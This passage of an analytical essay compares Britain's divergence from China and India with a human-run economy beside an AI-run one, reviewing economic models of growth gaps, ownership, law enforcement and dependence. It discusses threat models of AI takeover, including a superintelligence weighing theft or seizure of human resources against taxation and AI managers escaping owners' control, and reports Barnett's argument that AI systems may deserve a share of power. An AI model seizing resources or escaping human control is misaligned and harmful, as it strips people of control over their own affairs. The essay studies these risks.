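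Nobody has good estimates of most of these numbers, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. About 21% of the runs led back towards equality. In about 51%, the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's, which requires the leader's to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In 1950, after a much longer divergence, Britain's output per person was nearly 16 times China's.

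The 51% mostly reflects the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. He drew it evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five runs in eight had an intelligence explosion built in. Those runs produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, only 82 produced one, or about one in 18. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely should expect such a gap much less often. Sytsma warns that the results are not forecasts.

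He then tested what the follower could do once the leader's income was five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and construction. In "ecosystem containment", it limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how many of the hundredfold gaps each policy prevented within the 20 years.

| Policy | Strength | With an intelligence explosion (%) | Without one (%) |
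|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| | Medium | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| | Strong | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| | Medium | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| | Strong | 0.8 | 19.3 |

When the follower acted earlier, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps even with an intelligence explosion. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This seems right for an intelligence explosion, where the success rate fell quickly as the follower delayed. Without one, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points. That result rests on only about 80 runs.

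### Other work on gaps between countries

Most of the other works that apply the Great Divergence to AI describe less extreme changes. An early example is *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, a 2020 International Monetary Fund working paper by Cristian Alonso and colleagues. In their model, robots replace workers, and rich countries gain most because their high wages make robots more worthwhile. Investment then flows from poor countries to rich ones, so output in the poor countries can fall for a time. This matters for the argument from the precedent because, in the model, faster growth elsewhere can make the slower economy shrink in absolute terms.

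The UN Development Programme and the Council of Economic Advisers focus mainly on which countries can invest in AI and use it. In all of this work, the gap is between groups of people.

### From rival countries to people and machines

Davidson and Sytsma model rivals that can all use AI, so several of their assumptions would have to change before their results applied to a human-run economy beside an AI-run one.

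Copying matters most, because a human-run economy could not replace its own workers with AI to catch up. In Sytsma's terms, it would deliberately keep a gap in use open. People could still adopt medicines, materials and tools designed by AI systems, so their output might grow faster than it does today. But they could not multiply their workforce at will, and Davidson argues that this ability is what makes growth accelerate.

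The 50% threshold would also give people less protection. It protects a majority bloc because both sides grow by the same rule and the larger one pulls ahead. A human-run economy would not pull ahead like this, even with 99% of output. An AI-run economy that could make its own chips, power and robots could start at 1% and still overtake it. Until it could make these, the AI-run economy would need human-run suppliers for almost everything, so people would have the most leverage at the beginning.

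Sytsma also measures income per human worker. An AI-run economy might have hardly any human workers, so the comparison would have to use total output instead. Even then, a company with human directors and AI staff would have to be assigned to one economy or the other. Such companies could produce most of the world's output for a long time, which would make the gap hard to measure.

Finally, a human-run and an AI-run economy might be two sectors of one country that trade constantly. Sytsma leaves out trade in goods and services and assumes that AI systems remain under their operators' control. A model of the two economies would need to include that trade and could not assume that operators keep control.

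### A shrinking share with stable wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives a formal model that is closer to the human case. Restrepo is a Yale economist who sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. He assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work, given enough computing power (compute), and that the supply of compute keeps growing. The economy can keep growing without more of some kinds of work, perhaps including live performance, but not without more of bottleneck work, such as producing energy.

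He shows that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, though people may keep some of the rest to themselves. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute needed to replicate everything that human workers do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers earn A × H in total, so their share of income is H / (Q + H). Suppose that H stays at 100 while Q grows from 100 to 900 and then to 9,900. Labour's share falls from 50% to 10% and then to 1%, and it tends to zero as Q keeps growing, but total wages do not change. If compute grows at a steady rate, labour's share follows the same formula as a country's falling share of world output.

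Davidson predicts ever-faster growth, but Restrepo does not. Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, whereas Davidson lets a growing economy buy more of it. In Restrepo's basic model, output eventually grows as fast as compute. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute, but still at a steady rate. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call its predictions striking and praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms.

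Steady growth could still be very fast. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity rose from 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2007 to 10²¹ more recently, and that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would perform roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. If the more recent estimate describes 2023, capacity grew by about 54% a year, and at that rate machines would match the combined capacity of all human brains 26 to 37 years after 2023. This is a rough guide, since nobody knows how efficiently AGI would use its compute.

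Restrepo also argues that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as before, they would produce what they used to earn. If that were more than they earned outside the zone, moving them would raise total output, but a competitive economy would already have made any change that raised output. Wages outside the zone must therefore be at least as high as before AGI. The result applies to total wages, so workers in particular occupations could still lose a great deal when AI learned their last remaining task.

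Restrepo's no-AGI zone is essentially a protected human-run economy, and his argument assumes that it needs nothing scarce except its workers. A real one would have to compete with the AI-run economy for land and energy. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, because AGI would help increase the supply. He also shows that wages and rents together would still rise. But that rise would do little for workers who owned no land, because the rents would go to someone else.

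## Would a protected human economy be as exposed as China and India were?

A protected human economy would probably be less exposed than China or India at first, because people would start with the votes, control of the courts and most of the property. It could become more exposed later, because an AI-run economy might need less from people every year, whereas Britain always needed Indian soldiers and Chinese merchants.

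### Who would enforce the law?

The Qing dynasty faced a foreign power with its own parliament, courts and navy. A human-run economy would probably share a state with the AI-run one, so people could vote to tax data centres, limit their electricity or stop AI systems from owning land. They would also staff the courts and police, at least at first.

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models when such laws would work. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, that gives no weight to human welfare and needs something people own, such as zinc. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, people can fine it, cut its electricity or computing power, or disconnect it from the internet. Let C be the cost of punishing a theft and H the harm from letting it pass. People will punish only if

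C < H

If this holds and the punishment is harsh enough, buying is the cheaper option even for an AI that has no goodwill towards people.

Punishment would probably become more expensive as people came to rely on AI. If a theft does $1 billion of harm and switching off the AI system for a week costs $100 million, the threat to switch it off is believable. If the same system later runs hospitals, payments and the power grid, a week without it might cost $50 billion, and nobody would expect people to carry out the threat. A series of small harms could also go unpunished, because each would cost less than the punishment. The Qing court accepted the Treaty of Nanjing for a similar reason, as it saw the treaty as a small concession.

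The state might also exempt the AI-run economy from its laws. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which governments compete with foreign rivals by freeing AI companies from rules on land use, energy, intellectual property and data protection, and also help to finance and guard them. The rest of the economy still follows twentieth-century laws on competition, labour and the environment, and shrinks as a share of the whole.

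In Carvalho's scenario, AI companies absorb other businesses in two ways. Government backing lets them borrow cheaply, so they can outbid others for land, power stations and chip makers. They can also wait until a customer has dismissed its staff and reorganised around their AI, then raise the price and take most of the customer's profit.

These exemptions would resemble extraterritoriality in creating a separate legal regime inside a country's borders, though the country's own legislature would grant them and could withdraw them. But Carvalho expects income tax revenue to fall as people lose work and more of them need support. The government would then have to bargain with the AI companies for revenue. He presents all this as a worst case, and thinks it less likely if advanced AI is cheap enough for anyone to develop and run.

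The Cherokee, a Native American nation in what is now the south-eastern United States, may be a closer match than the Qing for a protected society inside a faster-growing state. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia ignored the ruling and President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the Cherokee to move west, and thousands died. The Cherokee could not vote in American elections, which is an important difference. But their case shows that a court ruling gives little protection when the officials who command the soldiers do not want to enforce it.

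A country's laws also apply only within its borders. Carvalho expects AI companies to shift profits to tax havens, which would make them hard for any one country to tax. And if one country protected its human-run economy while another let AI run almost everything, the first would be in the same position as the Qing, facing a foreign power that its courts could not reach.

### Would ownership keep people in control?

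Chinese and Indian people did not own Britain's factories. Some Indians lent the East India Company most of the money for its wars, but this entitled them only to interest, not to a say in how the Company governed. People today own nearly all the land, companies and computer chips from which an AI-run economy would grow, and shares in companies usually carry votes as well as dividends.

Millidge argues that this advantage would not last, using the landed aristocracy as a precedent. English landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital, but it was mainly in land, and factories, mines and railways came to earn far more than fields. Similarly, the most valuable assets in an AI-run economy might be ones that few people own today or that do not yet exist.

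Millidge argues that landowners would have struggled to spread their money across the new industries, because much of the growth goes to new firms, which outsiders find hard to buy into. Many early industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so they had little need for a landowner's money. Even today, an index fund mostly holds companies that are already large.

Landowners also lost their power to take most of what others earned. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could set a rent that took nearly all of the tenant's surplus. He had little idea what a cotton mill on the same field might earn, so the mill owner could keep more of the gain. Human investors would probably understand AI businesses even less. AI systems that could hold their own money might therefore keep part of what they earned and reinvest it.

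Even a small loss of this kind compounds. If people lose a fixed fraction of their share of all capital in each round of investment, then after n rounds

share = (1 − fraction lost)ⁿ

Their share takes 69 rounds to halve if they lose 1% of it each round, and 22 rounds to fall to a tenth if they lose 10%. Millidge thinks the people who already own capital capture less than half of new value even today, and faster growth would make each round shorter.

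The calculation is too pessimistic if some wealth also flows back to people through rents, wages or taxes. Let a be the fraction of their share that people lose in each round, and b the fraction of the AI systems' share that returns to them. The human share then settles at

b / (a + b)

If people lose 5% of their share in each round and receive 1% of the AI systems' share, they end up with a sixth of all capital, which is a steep fall but still well above zero. Most of what they receive would probably have to come from taxes, so the long-run value of ownership depends on the state's ability to tax.

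Millidge also doubts that owners would have much control even while they kept their shares. Shareholders in a large company already know far less than its managers do. If AI managers worked faster than any person could follow, people might still legally own everything long after they had stopped making the decisions.

Revolutions and land reforms dispossessed many European noble families that nobody now thinks of as rich. Some of Millidge's readers object that the aristocracy is a poor example of dispossession, because noble heirs are still very rich on average. Some British families did stay rich, especially those that owned land where cities grew. But eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps three or four million nobles, and far fewer people live off inherited land today. Britain, where the aristocracy declined peacefully, also supports Millidge's point about power, because the House of Lords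 lost its veto over most laws in 1911 while many of its members were still wealthy.

The better objection is that aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what its owners want, would remove much of the leakage in Millidge's argument. The aristocrats had to rely on managers and workers with interests of their own. If people owned 90% of the capital and aligned AI systems ran it, those systems would all work to make their owners richer. They would have as much knowledge as any rival and keep none of the gains.

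This would work only if aligned AI could compete with AI that had no human owner to serve, and if nobody took the property by force, neither of which is certain. Still, ownership could protect people much better than it protected the aristocracy, provided that researchers solve alignment, a technical problem with no counterpart in the nineteenth century.

But even if people as a whole kept their property, most individuals might have very little. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality keeps growing unless governments stop it, and most economists thought he was wrong about the past. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel ask whether he might be right about a future in which robots do the work.

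The future could differ from the past. Machines have so far needed workers to run them, so as owners accumulated machines, workers became scarcer relative to machines and wages rose. If machines can do the work themselves, accumulating more of them does less to raise wages, and people who start with more capital can keep pulling ahead. The poorer half of the world's adults own only about 2% of its wealth, so ownership would protect most people only if governments first spread it more widely.

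### Would anyone still need people?

Britain relied on Indian soldiers, taxpayers and lenders to rule India, and on Chinese merchants to trade in China. Indians and Chinese could therefore put some pressure on Britain by refusing to cooperate, as they did in Shanghai in 1925 and in India in the 1940s. Kulveit and colleagues, who look at taxation, security and law, fear that AI could end governments' dependence on people.

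Taxation gives governments a reason to educate their citizens and keep them productive. If most revenue came from AI companies, a government would have less reason to provide good schools or listen to voters. A ruler who relies on human soldiers cannot treat them or their families too badly, and soldiers can refuse orders. Police drones would carry out orders against a crowd that soldiers might refuse, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Judges and officials also use discretion when they apply the law, and AI systems that drafted and interpreted legislation would take over much of that discretion.

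People also have leverage as workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at around 60% and consumer spending at around 70%. Strikes and boycotts have force because companies depend on that labour and spending. A boycott would matter much less to companies that sold mainly to other AI-run companies.

Redistribution would not fully solve the problem. A government could keep people fed by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. But it would then have economic leverage over its citizens, who would no longer have much over it. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state, when the state also has less reason to serve people.

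Carvalho makes a similar argument about social classes. European elites extended the vote and paid for welfare partly because they feared strikes and revolution, which would have stopped production. Even a feudal lord needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith, but a rich family with robots could produce its own food, clothing and household services. A family that now sells cars and hires cooks pays several kinds of tax. If it used its car factory to make robots for itself instead, there would be no sales or wages to tax.

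The history of oil-rich states gives the dependence argument mixed support. The Gulf monarchies raise little tax from their citizens and allow them little political influence, which fits the argument. But they also pay generous benefits to people whose work they hardly need. Norway was a democracy before it discovered oil in 1969 and has remained one. This suggests that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them, perhaps for a long time. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army and government, so its history doesn't show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens' work.

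Being useful could also harm people. The East India Company took over Bengal for its tax revenue, and enslaved people were useful to their owners. An AI-run economy that did not need human workers would not gain from exploiting them. The danger would be neglect or displacement, and strikes and other usual responses to exploitation would do little against either.

### What could people copy?

Japan recovered its autonomy by copying Western factories, rifles and law codes. A human-run economy could copy the products of an AI-run economy, but not its AI workforce.

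Carvalho points out that the samurai, Japan's hereditary warriors and the most skilled swordsmen in the world, were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. The Japanese state survived partly because it replaced the samurai. If protection is meant to keep people in their jobs, copying Japan would save the state but defeat that purpose.

A country might do better to copy selectively, using AI for defence, auditing and law enforcement while keeping people in most other work. Ethiopia did something like this with imported rifles, which protected it only until weapons improved. Carvalho recommends that advanced countries outside the United States develop their own AI systems, which would reduce their dependence on foreigners. But selective copying would put AI at the centre of government, where losing control of it would matter most.

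People can also learn from AI. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the board game Go. Other players studied its moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 a human beat a leading Go program by exploiting a weakness its designers had missed.

Carvalho fears that skills will more often decline. In 2023 DeepMind reported that AlphaCode 2, a programming system, beat 85% of the participants in coding competitions, up from about half for its predecessor. A student who reads this has less reason to learn programming. If fewer students learn, the next generation has fewer skilled teachers and colleagues to learn from, and employers have more reason to use AI. He argues that AI could overtake most people partly because their skills declined.

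This feedback loop is plausible but speculative. Carvalho himself cites evidence that AI has so far raised productivity in customer support, medical diagnosis and software development. Protection might also break the loop, because a law that reserved some jobs for people would preserve a reason to train for them. Those jobs would teach skills useful inside the protected economy, though not necessarily skills that would help defend it.

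### What would the faster economy want?

Britain wanted tea, cotton, tax revenue and customers, all of which required living, working people. An AI-run economy would probably want land, energy and legal consent, such as building permits and property titles. Only the consent has to come from people, and it is worth paying for only while they can enforce a refusal.

Thompson is more optimistic, even if people are too weak to punish a superintelligence. If several superintelligences each control an area and people can move between areas, one that takes everything will lose its people to a rival. If a single superintelligence rules and people have nowhere to go, it still has a reason to limit what it takes, because people who expect to lose everything will stop producing. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who used it to explain why a secure autocrat taxes his subjects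 instead of robbing them.

Let S be what the superintelligence gains in the year it takes everything, and s what it can take in each later year, when people produce less. Let T be what it gains each year from moderate taxation. δ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures its patience, so that a gain of 100 next year is worth 100 × δ today. It will choose taxation if

δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

With S = 100, s = 10 and T = 40, a superintelligence taxes people if δ is at least 0.67. Thompson expects it to be very patient because it would have no natural lifespan.

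The East India Company's early rule in Bengal shows the risk of relying on a ruler's patience. The Company had a long-term interest in the province, but many of its employees wanted to make a fortune quickly and go home. A famine in 1769–70 killed a large part of the population, perhaps a third by estimates at the time. The governor, Warren Hastings, later reported that the Company had nevertheless collected more tax in 1771 than in 1768. An AI-run economy of competing companies could behave the same way, with each taking what it could before the others did.

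Thompson's result also depends on people being the best available producers. Suppose robots can run the mines better than people, so that the superintelligence gets 50 a year after seizing the mines instead of 10. Seizure would then bring in 100 at once and 50 a year after that, while taxation would bring in only 40 a year. Seizure would be the better choice however patient the superintelligence was, and a more patient one would gain even more from it.

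Thompson's answer is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might have more valuable things to do than mine zinc, so it would leave the mining to people. This is a sound argument for trade, but it does not guarantee people a living. If the land and energy that keep a miner alive would earn $30 a day powering AI, and the miner produces $20 of zinc a day, the landowner will rent to the AI. Carvalho similarly warns that replacing people could become the more energy-efficient choice even in work where they have a comparative advantage.

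In Thompson's bleakest case, a superintelligence has only one chance to take anything. People can then refuse to produce more than they need to live on, since the superintelligence cannot steal zinc they have not yet produced. If it is patient enough, it will pay them in advance to produce more. The idea comes from a study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa. Refusing to produce more would give people about the same leverage as a strike, so it too works only if the superintelligence needs what they produce.

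He also considers an AI that wants nothing people have but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they would pay with if it wanted nothing they had.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient superintelligence and people who can neither credibly threaten to punish it nor escape. That seems too reassuring, because his model leaves out the possibility that an AI-run economy would produce more if people were out of the way.

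Indigenous societies faced colonisers in roughly this situation. Carvalho considers their devastation the closest precedent for the worst effects of AI. Colonial governments took Indigenous land and children, suppressed rituals and disrupted hunting and fishing, leaving many communities unable to continue their old way of life or join the new economy. He focuses mainly on the collapse of skills and social ties, but the colonisers' motives may be an even closer parallel. Settlers in Australia and much of North America wanted the land and brought their own labour, whereas British officials in India needed Indian labour.

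Native Americans in the United States lost much of their land under the settlers' laws. Their holdings shrank from about 138 million acres in 1887 to 48 million in 1934. Congress divided reservations into individual plots and opened the remainder to settlers, and many Native Americans who received plots then sold them or lost them over unpaid taxes. Many Native Americans were not citizens until 1924, and some states kept them from voting afterward, so they had little influence over these laws.

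A human-run economy could likewise produce little of the world's output while occupying much of its land. Farming uses nearly half of the world's habitable land. If people produced 1% of world output but still occupied much of that farmland, AI-run companies would have a strong incentive to buy it or to lobby for laws that made it available.

The Indigenous precedent is harsher than the AI case in some ways. Epidemics killed a large part of the Indigenous population and weakened resistance, which a peaceful AI-run economy would not do. An AI-run economy would also have more places to expand than settlers did, because it could build in deserts or eventually in space. The Earth receives several thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, so an AI-run economy might give up very little by leaving people enough to live on. Peaceful coexistence is therefore possible, although someone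 would still have to choose it.

### Would a falling share of output be a warning?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that world GDP is overrated as a measure of AI progress, because AI could take over before growth accelerates. He therefore thinks people should not wait for faster growth before concluding that AI has become dangerous. He also criticises definitions of transformative AI that depend on faster growth, such as software able to raise the world economy's growth rate tenfold. In reply to a critic, he accepted that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better guide than world GDP, but he thought most of his points still applied.

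The history of China and India supports him, because both began to lose their autonomy while they still produced more than Britain. Military and fiscal signs were better warnings than output, and an observer who watched only output would have noticed the danger too late.

GDP could mislead in the other direction too. If rich households used robots to make most things for themselves, as Carvalho imagines, measured output might fall while their power grew. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking more direct measures, including AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems. These would come closer to measuring control, although companies might disagree about whether a person or an AI had really made a decision.

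People have one advantage over the Qing court of 1793, which had never seen an industrial power. They can study what happened to China and India, as Japan's officials studied China's 1842 defeat.

### Would losing relative power be bad?

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a company that aims to automate work, agrees with Millidge that people will probably lose their dominant position, even if the change is peaceful and governments regulate AI strictly. But he doesn't think this would necessarily be bad. He argues that sophisticated AI systems that pursue their own goals may deserve a share in the future, much as human children do. Someone who cares about these systems as well as people has less reason to mind if the human share of wealth and influence shrinks.

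Barnett also uses the aristocracy as an example. Nobles did not all share an interest in holding back industry, since many gained personally from industrial growth and some became industrialists. Over time, he says, they came to value the welfare of others above their class's dominance. People today could likewise accept the benefits of AI as individuals and eventually regard AI systems as fellow members of society.

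His point about individuals also describes fairly well how societies lose power. The bankers who backed the East India Company at Plassey gained from their choice, at least at first, and so did many of the Indians who lent it money or joined its army. Each decision could make sense for the person who made it, but together they helped a foreign company rule the country. This explains why people might give up control willingly, though it does not show that they would be glad of the result.

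Critics of Barnett's view say that it amounts to surrendering in advance to whoever takes over. They argue that if people can make any loss acceptable by changing their values to suit the winner, no outcome counts as bad. They also ask whether AI systems would care about people in return, and point out that people mostly do not show such concern for the animals they eat.

Barnett's moral argument depends on whether AI systems have experiences or interests that matter, which nobody knows. If they do, a future shared with them could be better than one that people dominate, but otherwise people would be giving up control to something that could not benefit from it. Kulveit and colleagues also regard the loss of control as a serious harm in itself. Even if living standards never fell, people could no longer direct resources towards the ends they chose.

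China and India both lost their autonomy by force, which shows why "peaceful" matters so much in Barnett's argument, though their history cannot decide the moral question. A peaceful loss of power might not stay peaceful once people were too weak to resist a change of terms.

### How the cases compare

The protections depend on one another, so people could lose several at once. Shares and land are worth little without courts that uphold property rights. Courts need officials and police to carry out their rulings, and a government that needs few people has less reason to keep those officials answerable to the public. Human usefulness therefore matters more than its single row in the table would imply, because other protections depend on it.

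| Feature | China and India | Human-run economy beside an AI-run one | Effect on exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A foreign power imposed treaties or conquered territory | Probably one state, with human voters and courts | Safer while people can enforce the law |
| Ownership | Few claims on the British economy | People own most assets at the start | Safer at first, mainly for those who own a lot |
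| Usefulness | Britain needed soldiers, taxpayers and merchants | AI could replace people in most roles | More exposed |
| Copying | Factories, rifles and law codes, as in Japan | Products and discoveries, but not the AI workforce | More exposed |
| What the faster economy wants | Tea, cotton, taxes and customers | Land, energy and legal consent | More exposed, unless it can easily find land and energy elsewhere |
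| Gap in growth rates | About 1.7 points a year | Uncertain, possibly tens of points | More exposed if the gap is large, because there is less time to respond |
| Output as a warning | Autonomy was lost while output was still large | AI could take control before growth speeds up | Similar |
| Unity | Many local people gained by helping the foreign power | Many people and companies gain by adopting AI | Similar |
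| Knowledge of the danger | Little experience of industrial powers | Historical precedents and an early public debate | Safer, if people act on it |
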